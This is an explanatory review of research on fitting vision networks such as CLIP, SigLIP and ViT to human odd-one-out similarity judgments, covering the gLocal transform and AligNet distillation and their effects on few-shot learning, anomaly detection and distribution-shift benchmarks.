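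### Three ways to fit the matrix

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) tested the effect on recognition. They fitted corrections to the THINGS choices for four versions of CLIP and four networks trained on ImageNet. All three types of correction use the alignment loss but differ in what else they penalize.

The *naive transform* minimizes

$$L_{\text{global}} + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

where $\|W\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty guards against overfitting by pulling every entry toward zero. But this also removes information. A direction that doesn't help predict human choices adds to the penalty without lowering the loss, so the fitting procedure shrinks it to almost nothing. If the invented network had a third coordinate for the number of objects in the picture, and this didn't affect people's choices, its weight would fall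 to about zero. One dog and three dogs would then look the same.

The *global transform* replaces the penalty:

$$L_{\text{global}} + \lambda \|W - aI\|^2$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $a$ is the average of the entries on $W$'s diagonal. The penalty pulls $W$ toward $aI$, which multiplies every representation by the same number and so leaves cosine similarities unchanged. In the example, the third coordinate would get a weight of 1.25, the average of 0.5 and 2, instead of zero. Avitan and Golan later used the same penalty because a strong naive penalty could make a network predict human choices worse than it did uncorrected.

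The *gLocal transform* (short for "global-local") adds a term that explicitly protects local structure:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{local}} + \lambda \|W - aI\|^2$$

The local term uses ImageNet photographs without their labels. For each photograph $i$, the softmax function turns its similarities to all the others into probabilities, once with the original representations ($p_{ij}$) and once with the corrected ones ($q_{ij}$). With $m$ photographs, the term is

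$$L_{\text{local}} = -\frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} \log q_{ij}$$

The penalty is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The most similar photographs have the highest probabilities, so losing a close neighbour increases the penalty more than moving a distant image does.

$\alpha$ controls the balance between fitting people's choices and preserving which images are close together in the model's representation. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ by how well the corrected model predicted human choices about held-out objects, not by its results on the recognition tests. The best $\alpha$ for OpenAI's two CLIP models was 0.1. Setting $\alpha$ to 1, which ignores the human choices, did not improve results on the recognition tests.

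### Why fitting human choices alone does damage

The team took 50,000 ImageNet photographs and found each one's nearest neighbour in the representation space of CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP. They then checked how often it was still the nearest neighbour after each correction:

- naive: 12.2% of photographs
- global: 73.7%
- gLocal: 76.3%

Most of the protection comes from the change of penalty, and the local term adds less than three points.

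The distances between individual THINGS objects help explain the damage. The table lists some of the pairs whose cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) changed most under the naive transform.

| Pair | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| curry, scrambled egg | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| otter, rhinoceros | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| cat, traffic light | 0.29 | 1.38 | 0.98 |
| handcuff, sugar cube | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.90 |

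CLIP originally placed a cat slightly closer to a traffic light than curry is to scrambled egg. Both corrections fix this, but the naive one also puts curry and scrambled egg at almost the same point. This does little harm on random triplets, which seldom contain three foods, but a classifier needs the lost differences to tell dishes apart. Judging by the neighbours of sample photographs, the naive transform seems to discard everything except meaning, whereas the gLocal space still reflects pose, colour and the number of objects.

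The naive transform generally moved different categories apart. Food and drink were one of the few pairs it brought closer together, and it moved animals away from plants less than from any other category.

A further analysis separated the ten directions along which the photographs vary most from the remaining 758. The gLocal space was closer to the naive space in the first ten directions and closer to the original space in the rest. The gLocal transform therefore mainly changes the broad layout, as intended.

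Preserving local structure causes almost no loss of agreement with human judgments. CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 46.7% on THINGS without correction and 60.1% with either the naive or the gLocal transform. Both transforms also raise its correlation with the arrangements collected by Cichy and colleagues from 0.36 to 0.73, although neither was fitted to those data. The conflict between human choices and local structure is therefore largely avoidable. Many different matrices fit the THINGS choices about equally well, and the naive penalty happens to select one that destroys other information.

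### Learning from five examples

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested few-shot learning by training a linear classifier on the representations with five examples per class. Averaged over six tasks, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 67.7% with its original representations, 47.6% after the naive transform and 69.9% after the gLocal transform. The naive transform made the network much more humanlike but lowered its accuracy by 20 points, so agreement with human judgments on THINGS doesn't guarantee better recognition.

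The table shows few-shot accuracy before and after the gLocal transform. The second CLIP model has the same design as the first but was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images.

| Task | CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 65.3 → 71.9% | 66.0 → 71.2% | 49.3 → 59.2% |
| Entity-30 | 66.9 → 70.0% | 65.6 → 67.9% | 50.2 → 54.1% |
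| CIFAR-100, 20 broad groups | 67.0 → 68.5% | 72.4 → 73.5% | 51.0 → 49.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 72.2 → 73.0% | 79.0 → 78.5% | 48.0 → 44.8% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 69.9 → 71.1% | 71.6 → 72.6% | 47.2 → 44.3% |
| DTD (textures) | 62.8 → 63.3% | 69.5 → 68.4% | 54.0 → 51.5% |

The gains are largest on Entity-13, which has the broadest classes and accounts for nearly half of the first network's total improvement. Five training examples of "mammal" cover at most five of the ten kinds of mammal available for training, and the test images show ten other kinds. The classifier can succeed only if mammals in general lie near one another, and fitting the human choices encourages this. Both CLIP models trained on LAION data got slightly worse on the most fine-grained tasks (CIFAR-100's individual classes and DTD's textures).

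This is an easier subpopulation shift than the one BREEDS was designed to test. In the original benchmark, the whole network is trained only on the training subclasses. Here the networks were already trained, and ResNet-50 had been trained on labeled images of every ImageNet class in the test. Only the small classifier on top is tested on subclasses it wasn't trained on.

It may seem odd that a linear correction affects a linear classifier at all. A classifier with weights $v$ on the corrected representation computes

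$$v^\top (Wx) = (W^\top v)^\top x$$

which is the same as a classifier with weights $W^\top v$ on the original. As long as $W$ is invertible, it makes no new boundary possible. It does change which boundary the training procedure chooses when a few examples leave many options open. The procedure penalizes large weights, so it prefers directions in which the images are widely spread, and $W$ determines which directions those are. This suggests that the benefit should shrink as examples become more plentiful, and the team did find the largest gains with the fewest examples.

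The correction also helps some few-shot learning methods. With Tip-Adapter, which combines a text description of each class with stored example images, the gLocal transform raised the Entity-13 accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 from 68.2% to 77.2%. It raised CIFAR-100 accuracy more, from 45.8% to 64.5%, but the ordinary classifier had reached 72.2% without any correction, so the transform recovered only part of the accuracy lost by using Tip-Adapter. For a CLIP trained on the smaller LAION-400M collection, the transform lowered accuracy with Tip-Adapter on all six tasks, by 0.8 to 3.7 points.

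### Detecting images that don't belong

In anomaly detection, a system is given only normal examples, such as photographs of cats, and has to flag anything else. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave each test image an anomaly score equal to its average cosine distance from the five most similar normal examples. They treated each class in turn as normal and all the others as anomalies, then averaged the results.

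They reported AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal image. Suppose two normal images score 0.1 and 0.3, and two anomalies score 0.2 and 0.4. The anomaly scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random scores would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%. Computing AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold above which an image counts as anomalous.

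The team also tested anomaly detection under subpopulation shift. In shifted CIFAR-100, three classes from each broad group serve as normal examples and two others are used for testing. For example, a system might be given bears, leopards and lions as normal examples, then have to accept tigers and wolves but flag trucks. The table gives AUROC before and after the gLocal transform.

| Test | CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-400M) | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) |
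|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 88.5 → 93.2 | 90.8 → 92.7 | 89.6 → 87.2 |
| Entity-30 | 91.3 → 95.5 | 92.5 → 95.0 | 93.5 → 89.6 |
| Living-17 | 97.3 → 97.7 | 96.6 → 96.3 | 98.3 → 89.9 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.7 → 92.5 | 90.1 → 93.2 | 90.6 → 88.7 |
| Shifted CIFAR-100 | 73.7 → 87.1 | 91.1 → 92.7 | 84.7 → 84.5 |

OpenAI's CLIP gained 13.4 points on shifted CIFAR-100, the largest improvement in the table. But the LAION-400M version, with the same design and a training set of about the same size, scored 91.1 without the correction. On this test, different training images helped more than the correction did. Both CLIP models improved on the two Entity tests and Nonliving-26, which is better evidence for the correction. Living-17 left little room for improvement, perhaps because its classes, such as bears, contain animals that already look alike.

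OpenAI's CLIP also improved on anomaly detection without a shift, for example from 88.5 to 95.8 on CIFAR-100's broad groups. The LAION-2B version rose from 98.1 to 98.5 on the same test, so it already beat the previous best of 97.3 without the correction.

The naive transform was less harmful here than in few-shot learning. It raised the average AUROC for two of the three CLIP models and lowered it for the third, though the gLocal transform did better for all three. Losing the differences within a broad category may do little harm when the task is to decide whether something belongs to that category. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* also concludes from later research that the benefits of alignment depend on the task, noting that it helps retrieve similar images but may hurt classification.

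### Networks trained on ImageNet mostly get worse

According to the 2023 paper, the gLocal transform had almost no effect on few-shot learning outside the Entity tasks for networks trained only on ImageNet, and did not improve anomaly detection. The detailed results for the four networks, AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, are worse than that. On the four few-shot tasks outside Entity, all 16 scores fell, by between 0.9 and 7.4 points. In anomaly detection, 35 of 36 scores fell. ResNet-50 lost more than eight points on Living-17, even though better global structure was supposed to help with this kind of shift.

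Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the transform can work only if a network already represents the concepts people use to organize objects, and that ImageNet networks may not. The first claim is mathematically right, because $W$ can reweight and combine existing information but can't add any. If the invented network had only its texture coordinate, the lizard and the leaf would both be at 3, and no matrix could separate them.

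There is also some evidence that ImageNet networks contain less of the relevant information. Before correction, VGG-16 agrees with people 52.1% of the time on THINGS, and a CLIP based on ResNet-50 agrees 52.8% of the time. A linear correction raises VGG-16 to 55.9% and this CLIP to 59.9%. Both are convolutional networks, so the difference isn't due to the transformers used in other versions of CLIP. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) also looked at triplets on which people almost certainly agree. ImageNet networks got 10 to 30% of these wrong without correction, while most image/text networks made almost no errors.

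But the same study found that most networks, including many trained on ImageNet, contain the broad properties that matter most to people. Missing concepts also explain a small gain better than a loss, because if no matrix could improve the arrangement much, the best correction for recognition would change little.

The ResNet-50 results suggest that the fitting method is partly responsible for the loss, because a different penalty avoids it. The network's average AUROC across the nine anomaly detection tasks is 93.0 without correction, 89.6 with the gLocal transform and 93.2 with the global transform. Its few-shot average is also slightly higher with the global transform than with either alternative. The evidence is inconclusive, however, because the other three ImageNet networks did worse at anomaly detection with either transform than without correction.

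One possible reason is that the team chose the settings that best matched human choices. If a network doesn't have quite the right information, the best match may come from amplifying features that happen to predict choices about the 1,854 THINGS photographs but group other images badly. Counting how many nearest neighbours the ImageNet networks keep after the correction, as the team did for CLIP ViT-L/14, would help test this.

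The gains for CLIP seem to depend on the content of the human choices, since fitting the same transform to deliberately wrong answers did not produce them. But these gains are in learning broad categories from a few examples and in detecting anomalies, and the study did not test blurred photographs, sketches or adversarial perturbations. A correction applied after the network has processed an image can't restore information the network has lost. Fine-tuning all of a network's weights can change what it extracts from the image. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* reports that nine networks fine-tuned in this way rose on average from 48.0% to 57.9% on THINGS.

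## How can a whole network be fine-tuned on human judgments?

Fine-tuning a whole network is much more prone to overfitting than fitting a single matrix. THINGS contains 4.7 million human choices but only 1,854 images, so each image appears in about 7,600 triplets. A mid-sized vision transformer such as ViT-B has 87 million weights, enough to memorize how people judge those images without learning anything that applies to other images.

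For their 2025 paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv1 and a SigLIP network directly on the THINGS choices, trying many combinations of training settings. In almost every case, the network became worse than the original at learning ImageNet's classes from one example each. Lampinen and Greff say that networks trained this way overfit immediately and forget many of their earlier skills.

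The team instead proposed AligNet, a method that uses the human choices only to correct the representations of one network, the *teacher*. The teacher then labels millions of new triplets, and other networks, the *students*, learn to reproduce its labels. AligNet is also the name of the dataset of labelled triplets.

### Fitting the teacher to human probabilities

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a large image/text network that represents each image by 1,152 numbers. Muttenthaler and colleagues left its weights frozen and fitted a correction of the form

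$$x' = Wx + b$$

where $W$ is a matrix of about 1.3 million weights and $b$ is a list of numbers that shifts every image by the same amount. As in the global transform, a penalty pulls $W$ toward a multiple of the identity matrix, which helps preserve each image's nearest neighbours.

The main change from the earlier transforms is the correction's training target. The earlier loss treated each participant's answer as the only correct one, even if most people would have chosen differently. The new loss uses VICE's estimated probabilities for all three answers, averaged over 50 random draws.

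The correction raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, about five points below the noise ceiling. On the Levels triplets, this type of correction matched human choices, disagreements and response times at least as well as the gLocal transform did. It also takes fewer resources to fit, because it doesn't need the extra set of photographs that gLocal uses to protect local structure.

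### Generating ten million triplets

The team computed the teacher's corrected representations of the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs and, without using the ImageNet labels, sorted them into 500 clusters with *k*-means. *K*-means assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. The team then drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. On average, a photograph appears in only about 23 triplets.

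The clusters are useful because random triplets rarely contain two similar images. If all 500 clusters were the same size, only about 0.6% of random triplets would include two images from the same cluster. Students trained on random triplets also did consistently worse at learning from one example.

Clusters determine which images appear together, but each triplet's label comes from the teacher's similarities, which the softmax function turns into three probabilities. These contain more information than the choice of odd one out. Suppose one triplet shows two lizards and a dog, and another shows two lizards and a truck. The dog and the truck are the odd ones out, but we can't tell from those choices whether lizards are more like dogs or trucks. The teacher, however, might give the dog a 0.90 probability of being the odd one out and the truck 0.98, leaving 0.05 for each lizard in the first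 triplet and 0.01 in the second. A student can learn from many such differences that lizards belong nearer to dogs than to trucks.

The teacher model labeled all ten million of these triplets without human judges. Its labels combine the preferences of the THINGS participants with what SigLIP had learned from captioned photographs, and they include any mistakes the teacher makes.

Muttenthaler and colleagues found no further benefit from using more than ten million triplets. Using 100 times fewer images, or 100 times fewer triplets, kept most of the improvement in few-shot learning. About 13,000 photographs therefore seem to be nearly enough. That is only seven times as many as THINGS has, so a shortage of images may not be the only reason that direct fine-tuning on THINGS failed. The researchers also suggest that it failed because the THINGS triplets are random and each one usually has a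 single answer rather than probabilities.

### Training the students

A student computes its own representations of the three images, takes the dot product of each pair and converts the results into probabilities. Training minimizes

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_{s,k}\,\ln\frac{p_{s,k}}{q_{s,k}} \;+\; \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

Here $p_{s,k}$ and $q_{s,k}$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for option $k$ in triplet $s$, and $B$ is the number of triplets processed at once. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The second term penalizes differences between the student's current weights $\theta$ and its original weights $\theta_0$, which makes the student less likely to lose what it learned before fine-tuning. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength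 of this penalty.

Suppose the teacher's probabilities for a triplet are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student's are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The divergence is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.392 - 0.139 - 0.069 = 0.184$$

or about 0.18 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If training moves the student to (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), the divergence falls to 0.02. A student at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) would choose the same image as the teacher, but its divergence would be 0.59 because it is far too certain. The loss therefore teaches the student how confident to be as well as what to choose.

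The slope of the divergence with respect to each of the student's similarities is proportional to the student's probability minus the teacher's. In the example, these differences are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A training step therefore tends to raise the similarity of the first pair and lower the other two, and the slope is twice as steep for the second pair as for the third.

The softmax temperature is 1 for the teacher and 100 for the student, a value the team chose by testing several. A high value makes sense for the student because the dot product of two lists of 768 numbers can be large. If two similarities differ by 10, a temperature of 1 makes one option about 22,000 times as likely as the other, while a temperature of 100 makes it only 1.1 times as likely. The teacher doesn't need a high temperature because its correction was fitted at a temperature of 1.

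The main student networks are seven vision transformers: ImageNet classifiers in three sizes, DINOv1, DINOv2, CapPa and a mid-sized SigLIP. Fine-tuning takes several orders of magnitude less computation than training a network from scratch, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025).

To test whether students need their original training, the team also trained a ViT-B from random starting weights on the AligNet triplets alone. Its judgments on THINGS matched people's almost as well as the other students' did. But when trained on one example of each ImageNet class, it reached only about 27% accuracy, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. A network can learn how people group objects from the triplets alone, but they don't replace ordinary training.

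### Agreement with people after fine-tuning

The table gives odd-one-out accuracy before and after fine-tuning. The three columns on the right are the types of Levels triplet.

| Network | THINGS | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small classifier) | 39.3 → 59.4% | 40.1 → 67.1% | 51.3 → 58.9% | 92.2 → 93.8% |
| ViT-B (medium classifier) | 34.9 → 60.5% | 36.1 → 67.7% | 46.0 → 60.0% | 88.7 → 94.0% |
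| ViT-L (large classifier) | 34.8 → 60.8% | 35.5 → 68.6% | 40.8 → 59.5% | 93.7 → 94.2% |
| CapPa | 40.6 → 62.1% | 43.0 → 66.1% | 49.4 → 60.2% | 70.4 → 93.1% |
| DINOv1 | 46.8 → 60.6% | 52.4 → 65.7% | 62.9 → 62.9% | 90.1 → 94.0% |
| DINOv2 | 51.2 → 62.1% | 57.4 → 68.6% | 57.7 → 62.2% | 89.7 → 93.5% |
| SigLIP (medium) | 43.2 → 62.5% | 46.9 → 68.5% | 53.4 → 60.9% | 82.0 → 93.8% |
| Teacher (linear correction only) | 44.2 → 61.7% | 50.2 → 68.0% | 57.3 → 58.9% | 90.4 → 93.1% |

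The two larger ImageNet classifiers improved most on THINGS, and fine-tuning helped them far more than a linear correction did. ViT-L reached 44.4% with the linear correction and 60.8% with fine-tuning, so its original representation lacked information that the network could learn to extract from the same photographs. SigLIP already reached 61.5% with the linear correction, and fine-tuning the whole network added only one point.

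Scores on Levels rose most for coarse-grained triplets, as the team had predicted. The "93.5 percent" improvement in the Max Planck Society announcement is the relative increase in ViT-L's score, which rose 33 percentage points, from 35.5% to 68.6%.

The fine-grained gains are smaller but more surprising, because the THINGS choices mostly concern broad categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that combining these choices with the teacher's existing local structure improves the match to human similarity judgments in general. All seven students scored higher than the teacher on the fine-grained triplets, though ViT-S by less than a tenth of a point. DINOv1's score, already the highest at this level, did not change.

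Fine-grained agreement with the older human ratings improved for pairs of animals and pairs of automobiles, but not noticeably for fruits, furniture or vegetables. The researchers think this is because THINGS has more objects related to animals and automobiles. If so, the method may help less with kinds of object that are rare in the human data.

On sets of pictures that people had arranged on a screen, ViT-B's correlation with human similarity judgments rose from 0.06 to 0.75 for Cichy and colleagues' data and from 0.05 to 0.66 for King and colleagues' data. The more than 14-fold increase that the paper reports comes from the King data, and it is so large mainly because the original correlation was close to zero.

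Fine-tuning had little effect on a very different kind of similarity, tested with the BAPPS dataset, in which people compared small image patches that had been distorted in various ways. Most students improved slightly, but DINOv1 became worse on one of the dataset's two parts. The test used the networks' first five layers, whereas fine-tuning mainly changes later ones.

### Does the students' uncertainty resemble people's?

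Learning from probabilities should also make a student network's predictions less certain on triplets that people find difficult. To check this, the researchers compared the entropy of each network's probabilities with people's response times on Levels. The median response took 2.0 seconds for class-boundary triplets, 3.1 for fine-grained ones and 3.3 for coarse-grained ones.

Before fine-tuning, the networks' uncertainty barely correlated with response times on coarse-grained triplets (−0.01 to 0.18). Muttenthaler and colleagues report correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 after fine-tuning. Their supplement puts these values closer to 0.4, which would still be a large increase. Correlations also rose for the other two types of triplet, though the original networks had already reached 0.21 to 0.43 on class-boundary triplets.

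Response time is an imperfect measure of uncertainty, since people can also be slow when they are distracted or a picture is hard to make out. Its correlation with how much people disagreed about a triplet was only 0.33 for coarse-grained triplets and 0.44 for class-boundary ones. But only five people judged each triplet, so the measure of disagreement is also very rough.

### How the categories regroup

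To see how fine-tuning had changed the representations, the team compared distances between ImageNet photographs before and after it. Fine-tuning tends to make all distances larger, so they expressed each distance in standard deviations relative to the others in the same network. They then sorted pairs of photographs by how closely their classes are related in the word hierarchy WordNet. The table shows the average changes for ViT-B, with examples from Lampinen and Greff.

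| Relationship | Example | Change in relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same specific category | Two golden retrievers | −1.73 |
| Same basic category | Golden retriever and poodle | −1.51 |
| Same broad category | Poodle and owl | −0.75 |
| Different broad categories | Owl and truck | +0.40 |

The more closely related two photographs were, the more they moved toward each other. SigLIP, DINOv1 and DINOv2 showed the same order. Because the distances are relative, some pairs had to move apart if others moved closer, so the informative result is which pairs moved closer. Living things also moved closer to one another and away from nonliving things, while nonliving things moved closer to one another by less.

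Individual images show the same change. In a two-dimensional map of one classifier's representations, pictures of a buffalo, a spider and grass were close together before fine-tuning and far apart afterwards. Lizards were near some plants and fruits in ViT-B's representations and moved toward other animals. In similar maps of four networks, animals and food separated clearly from manufactured things such as furniture, clothes and musical instruments.

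The loss applies only to the final representation, but ViT-B's earlier layers shifted in the same direction, and later layers changed more. A linear correction leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

Lampinen and Greff point out that the students learned this hierarchy without explicit training on it. The loss contains no category names or levels. But the training data strongly encourage this arrangement, because two images in every triplet come from the same cluster and the teacher's probabilities show how far away the third should be. The regrouping confirms that the students learned what the triplets were meant to teach, but the hierarchy did not emerge by itself.

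### Do different students become alike?

The students' arrangements differed widely before fine-tuning, especially those of the supervised classifiers, and were similar afterwards. Their scores on THINGS ranged from 34.8% to 51.2% before fine-tuning and from 59.4% to 62.5% afterwards. Muttenthaler and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the fine-tuned students in their agreement with people, either on THINGS or on the two sets of arrangements.

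They attribute the convergence to the students' closer match with the human hierarchy of concepts. However, all the students learned from the same teacher, and training networks to reproduce one set of similarities would probably make them more alike even if those similarities were not humanlike. The convergence is therefore weak evidence that human judgments give networks a common structure.

Born and colleagues later found similar behaviour on a new task, using the fine-tuned versions of DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT-B. With their method for taking a context image into account, the three models predicted human choices almost equally well. An ordinary linear correction fitted to the new choices also improved all three, even without using the context image. AligNet had therefore brought the models closer to human judgments, but had not given them the best arrangement for every similarity task.

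### Learning from one example

The researchers also tested one-shot learning, using linear classifiers on the frozen representations. They used ten image datasets, covering subjects such as birds, flowers, textures, scenes and land seen from above, to compare four networks before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 comparisons. The largest gain that Muttenthaler and colleagues mention is for DINOv2 on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where accuracy rose to 2.7 times its original level. The Max Planck Society announcement overstates the results when it says that the fine-tuned models show no loss in performance, since accuracy did not improve in eight of the comparisons.

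A likely explanation for the gain on pet breeds is that photographs of the same breed moved closer together, as photographs within a specific ImageNet category did. Better global structure alone is a less likely explanation, because placing dogs closer to owls than to trucks doesn't help a classifier tell a beagle from a basset hound. The students probably learned much of this tighter grouping from SigLIP, because the THINGS choices contain almost no information about breeds, and a control experiment with an uncorrected teacher also produced much of the few-shot gain.

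Networks already trained on ImageNet, including DINOv1 and the ViT-B classifier, still got better at learning ImageNet's classes from one example each after fine-tuning. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that the benefit doesn't come merely from seeing ImageNet photographs during fine-tuning. It could also come from the teacher, which had learned from a much larger dataset.

Stronger image/text networks improved less. CLIP generally improved more than SigLIP but remained less accurate. SigLIP2, a newer version with better original representations, improved less than SigLIP but still gained in most few-shot tests.

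### Larger classifiers gain more

With ten examples per class, average accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points for ViT-S (22 million weights), 6.3 for ViT-B (87 million) and 8.3 for ViT-L (305 million). The researchers suggest that a larger network can more easily take in the additional information about broad categories.

The larger classifiers also started with less humanlike representations, so they may have gained an advantage partly because they had more to correct. That would explain why they caught up with ViT-S but not why they overtook it. Fine-tuning reversed the order of the three networks on THINGS and the coarse-grained triplets, as it did on the BREEDS tests of subpopulation shift. The final differences in agreement are small, though, at about 1.3 points on THINGS and 1.5 on the coarse-grained triplets.

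This is consistent with the 2022 finding that larger networks are not more humanlike. Training only on ImageNet labels does not specifically push a larger classifier to arrange broad categories as people do, but the larger classifier may have more capacity to learn that arrangement from a teacher. The evidence comes from three networks, all trained on ImageNet labels, so it is unclear whether size would have the same effect in networks trained on larger and more varied image collections.

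## Which kinds of image shift does the fine-tuning help with?

Fine-tuning clearly helped with some of the kinds of image shift that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested, but it made little difference, or did slight harm, with others. When Lampinen and Greff announced AligNet, they described the benefit more generally, writing that the fine-tuned networks made more reliable decisions when the type of image changed.

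For each test, the researchers froze the network and trained a linear probe to predict the class from its representations. They did this with both the original and the fine-tuned network, so a difference in accuracy reflects a difference in the representations. The results don't show what would happen if someone retrained all of a network's weights for a new task, as people often do.

### New members of a familiar category

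In the BREEDS tests of subpopulation shift, the readout is trained on some subclasses of each superclass and tested on others. Fine-tuning improved every main student's accuracy on all four BREEDS sets. The networks with the lowest original accuracy improved the most.

The lizard superclass in Entity-30, "saurian", illustrates why regrouping broad categories should help. Suppose the training lizards are mostly brown and one kind of test lizard is bright green. An invented network has one coordinate for greenness and one for animacy. The training lizards average (1, 0.5), the training examples of another superclass, "fruit", average (5, −0.5), and the green lizard is at (4, 0.5). Fine-tuning halves the first coordinate and multiplies the second by four. A simple classifier that chooses the nearest average then changes its answer:

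| | Distance to lizards | Distance to fruits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.0 | 1.4 | fruit |
| After | 1.5 | 4.0 | lizard |

Before fine-tuning, greenness separates the training examples best, so the classifier relies on it and misclassifies a lizard of the wrong colour. After fine-tuning, animacy separates them better, so the classifier relies on that instead and classifies the lizard correctly. A trained readout is more flexible than this classifier, but it also tends to rely on whatever separates the training examples most widely.

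Moving photographs of lizards toward those of animals in general would not help a readout tell lizards from the other animal superclasses. But fine-tuning also pulled photographs from the same basic category together, so photographs of lizards should have moved toward each other even more than toward those of dogs.

The test subclasses in BREEDS also appear in AligNet's training, because the AligNet triplets include photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Fine-tuning has therefore already placed the test lizards near other lizards, and only the readout is trained without them. A stricter test would leave the test subclasses out of the triplets.

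The triplet task and BREEDS are closely related, as results for the ViT-B that Muttenthaler and colleagues trained from random weights show. Before training on the triplets, it was by far the worst network on BREEDS. Afterwards it matched the pretrained students on Entity-13 and Entity-30 and was only slightly behind on Living-17 and Nonliving-26, although it had learned only which photographs are alike from the triplets. It remained far behind the others on the ImageNet test sets described below.

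### Photographs that models misclassify

The other tests use all or some of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with different images or labels. One of these tests, ImageNet ReaL, hardly counts as a shift, because it keeps ImageNet's test photographs and corrects their labels. It is useful for measuring how much fine-tuning improves ordinary accuracy.

| Test set | What differs from ordinary ImageNet | Average gain (percentage points) |
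|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs selected because a model misclassified them | 5.6 |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur and other corruptions | 1.8 |
| ImageNet ReaL | Corrected labels | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other renditions | 1.4 |

Across all the test sets, including the re-collected photographs of ImageNet-V2, the average gain was 2.6 points. If that average weights every test set equally, it implies a gain of between two and three points on ImageNet-V2.

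The fine-tuning helped most on ImageNet-A. The largest gain was 9.5 percentage points, apparently for CapPa, whose accuracy rose to 1.6 times its original level. Together, these figures imply a rise from about 16% to 25%, which is still far below human accuracy.

A gain on these natural adversarial examples fits the idea that category structure matters. Fine-tuning moves animals away from things that only look like them, so a classifier should be less likely to label an alligator a cliff. It should help less when the classifier labels an alligator a lynx, since both are animals. Counting how many errors of each type fine-tuning removed would test this explanation.

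Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuning simply improves ordinary recognition. Scores on ImageNet-A rise quickly whenever a network gets better at that. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which compares 55 networks, gives a rough idea of how quickly. Pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet raised ViT-B from 80.9% to 88.8% on ReaL and from 11.4% to 44.5% on ImageNet-A, or about 4.2 points on ImageNet-A for each point on ReaL. The ratio was 2.7 for ViT-S and 4.8 for ViT-L.

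AligNet's average gains are 5.6 points on ImageNet-A and 1.5 on ReaL, a ratio of 3.7, which is well within that range. The comparison is crude because these averages combine networks of very different strength. The fine-tuned networks do make fewer errors on ImageNet-A's misleading photographs, but the ratio suggests that much of this gain may come from better recognition in general rather than special resistance to such photographs.

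### Damaged pictures and unusual styles

The gains on corrupted pictures and renditions were about the same size as the gain on ReaL, which uses unaltered photographs. On average, therefore, fine-tuning made the readout slightly more accurate overall but did little to reduce the accuracy lost to blur or an unusual style. The SigLIP networks became slightly worse on both corrupted pictures and renditions.

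Muttenthaler and colleagues say this fits what they expected. They think AligNet helps a network learn clearer concepts, which doesn't prevent mistakes caused by the corruption or artistic style itself. The result is also consistent with the training data, because the triplets consist of ordinary ImageNet photographs and nothing in them specifically teaches a network to represent a blurred lizard like a sharp one.

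Renditions are a less obvious case, because a painted lizard is still plainly a lizard and a network with clearer concepts might be expected to recognize it. SigLIP originally learned from a huge collection of captioned web images, which probably contained many drawings and paintings. Fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs could have weakened some of what it learned from them, which may explain its slight decline. No experiment has tested this.

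### Do stronger networks gain less?

On BREEDS, the untrained ViT-B gained the most and SigLIP-So400m gained the least. SigLIP-So400m is the teacher, and the team also fine-tuned it on its own labels. It started with the highest accuracy and still improved on all four sets, though some students beat it on Entity-30.

The method may work just as well on strong networks even if their gains are smaller. A network that improves from 60% to 80% accuracy gains 20 points, and one that improves from 90% to 95% gains only five, but both make half as many errors as before. But this can't explain cases in which a network gets worse.

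The image/text networks provide the best evidence that the benefit can disappear in stronger networks. As in few-shot learning, CLIP generally gained more than the stronger SigLIP, and SigLIP more than SigLIP2. Fine-tuning still helped SigLIP2 in most of the BREEDS tests, but its effect on the ImageNet test sets was negligible or harmful. The labels came from an older SigLIP network, so they may have added little to what SigLIP2 already represented. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest using the largest SigLIP2 as a stronger teacher in future work.

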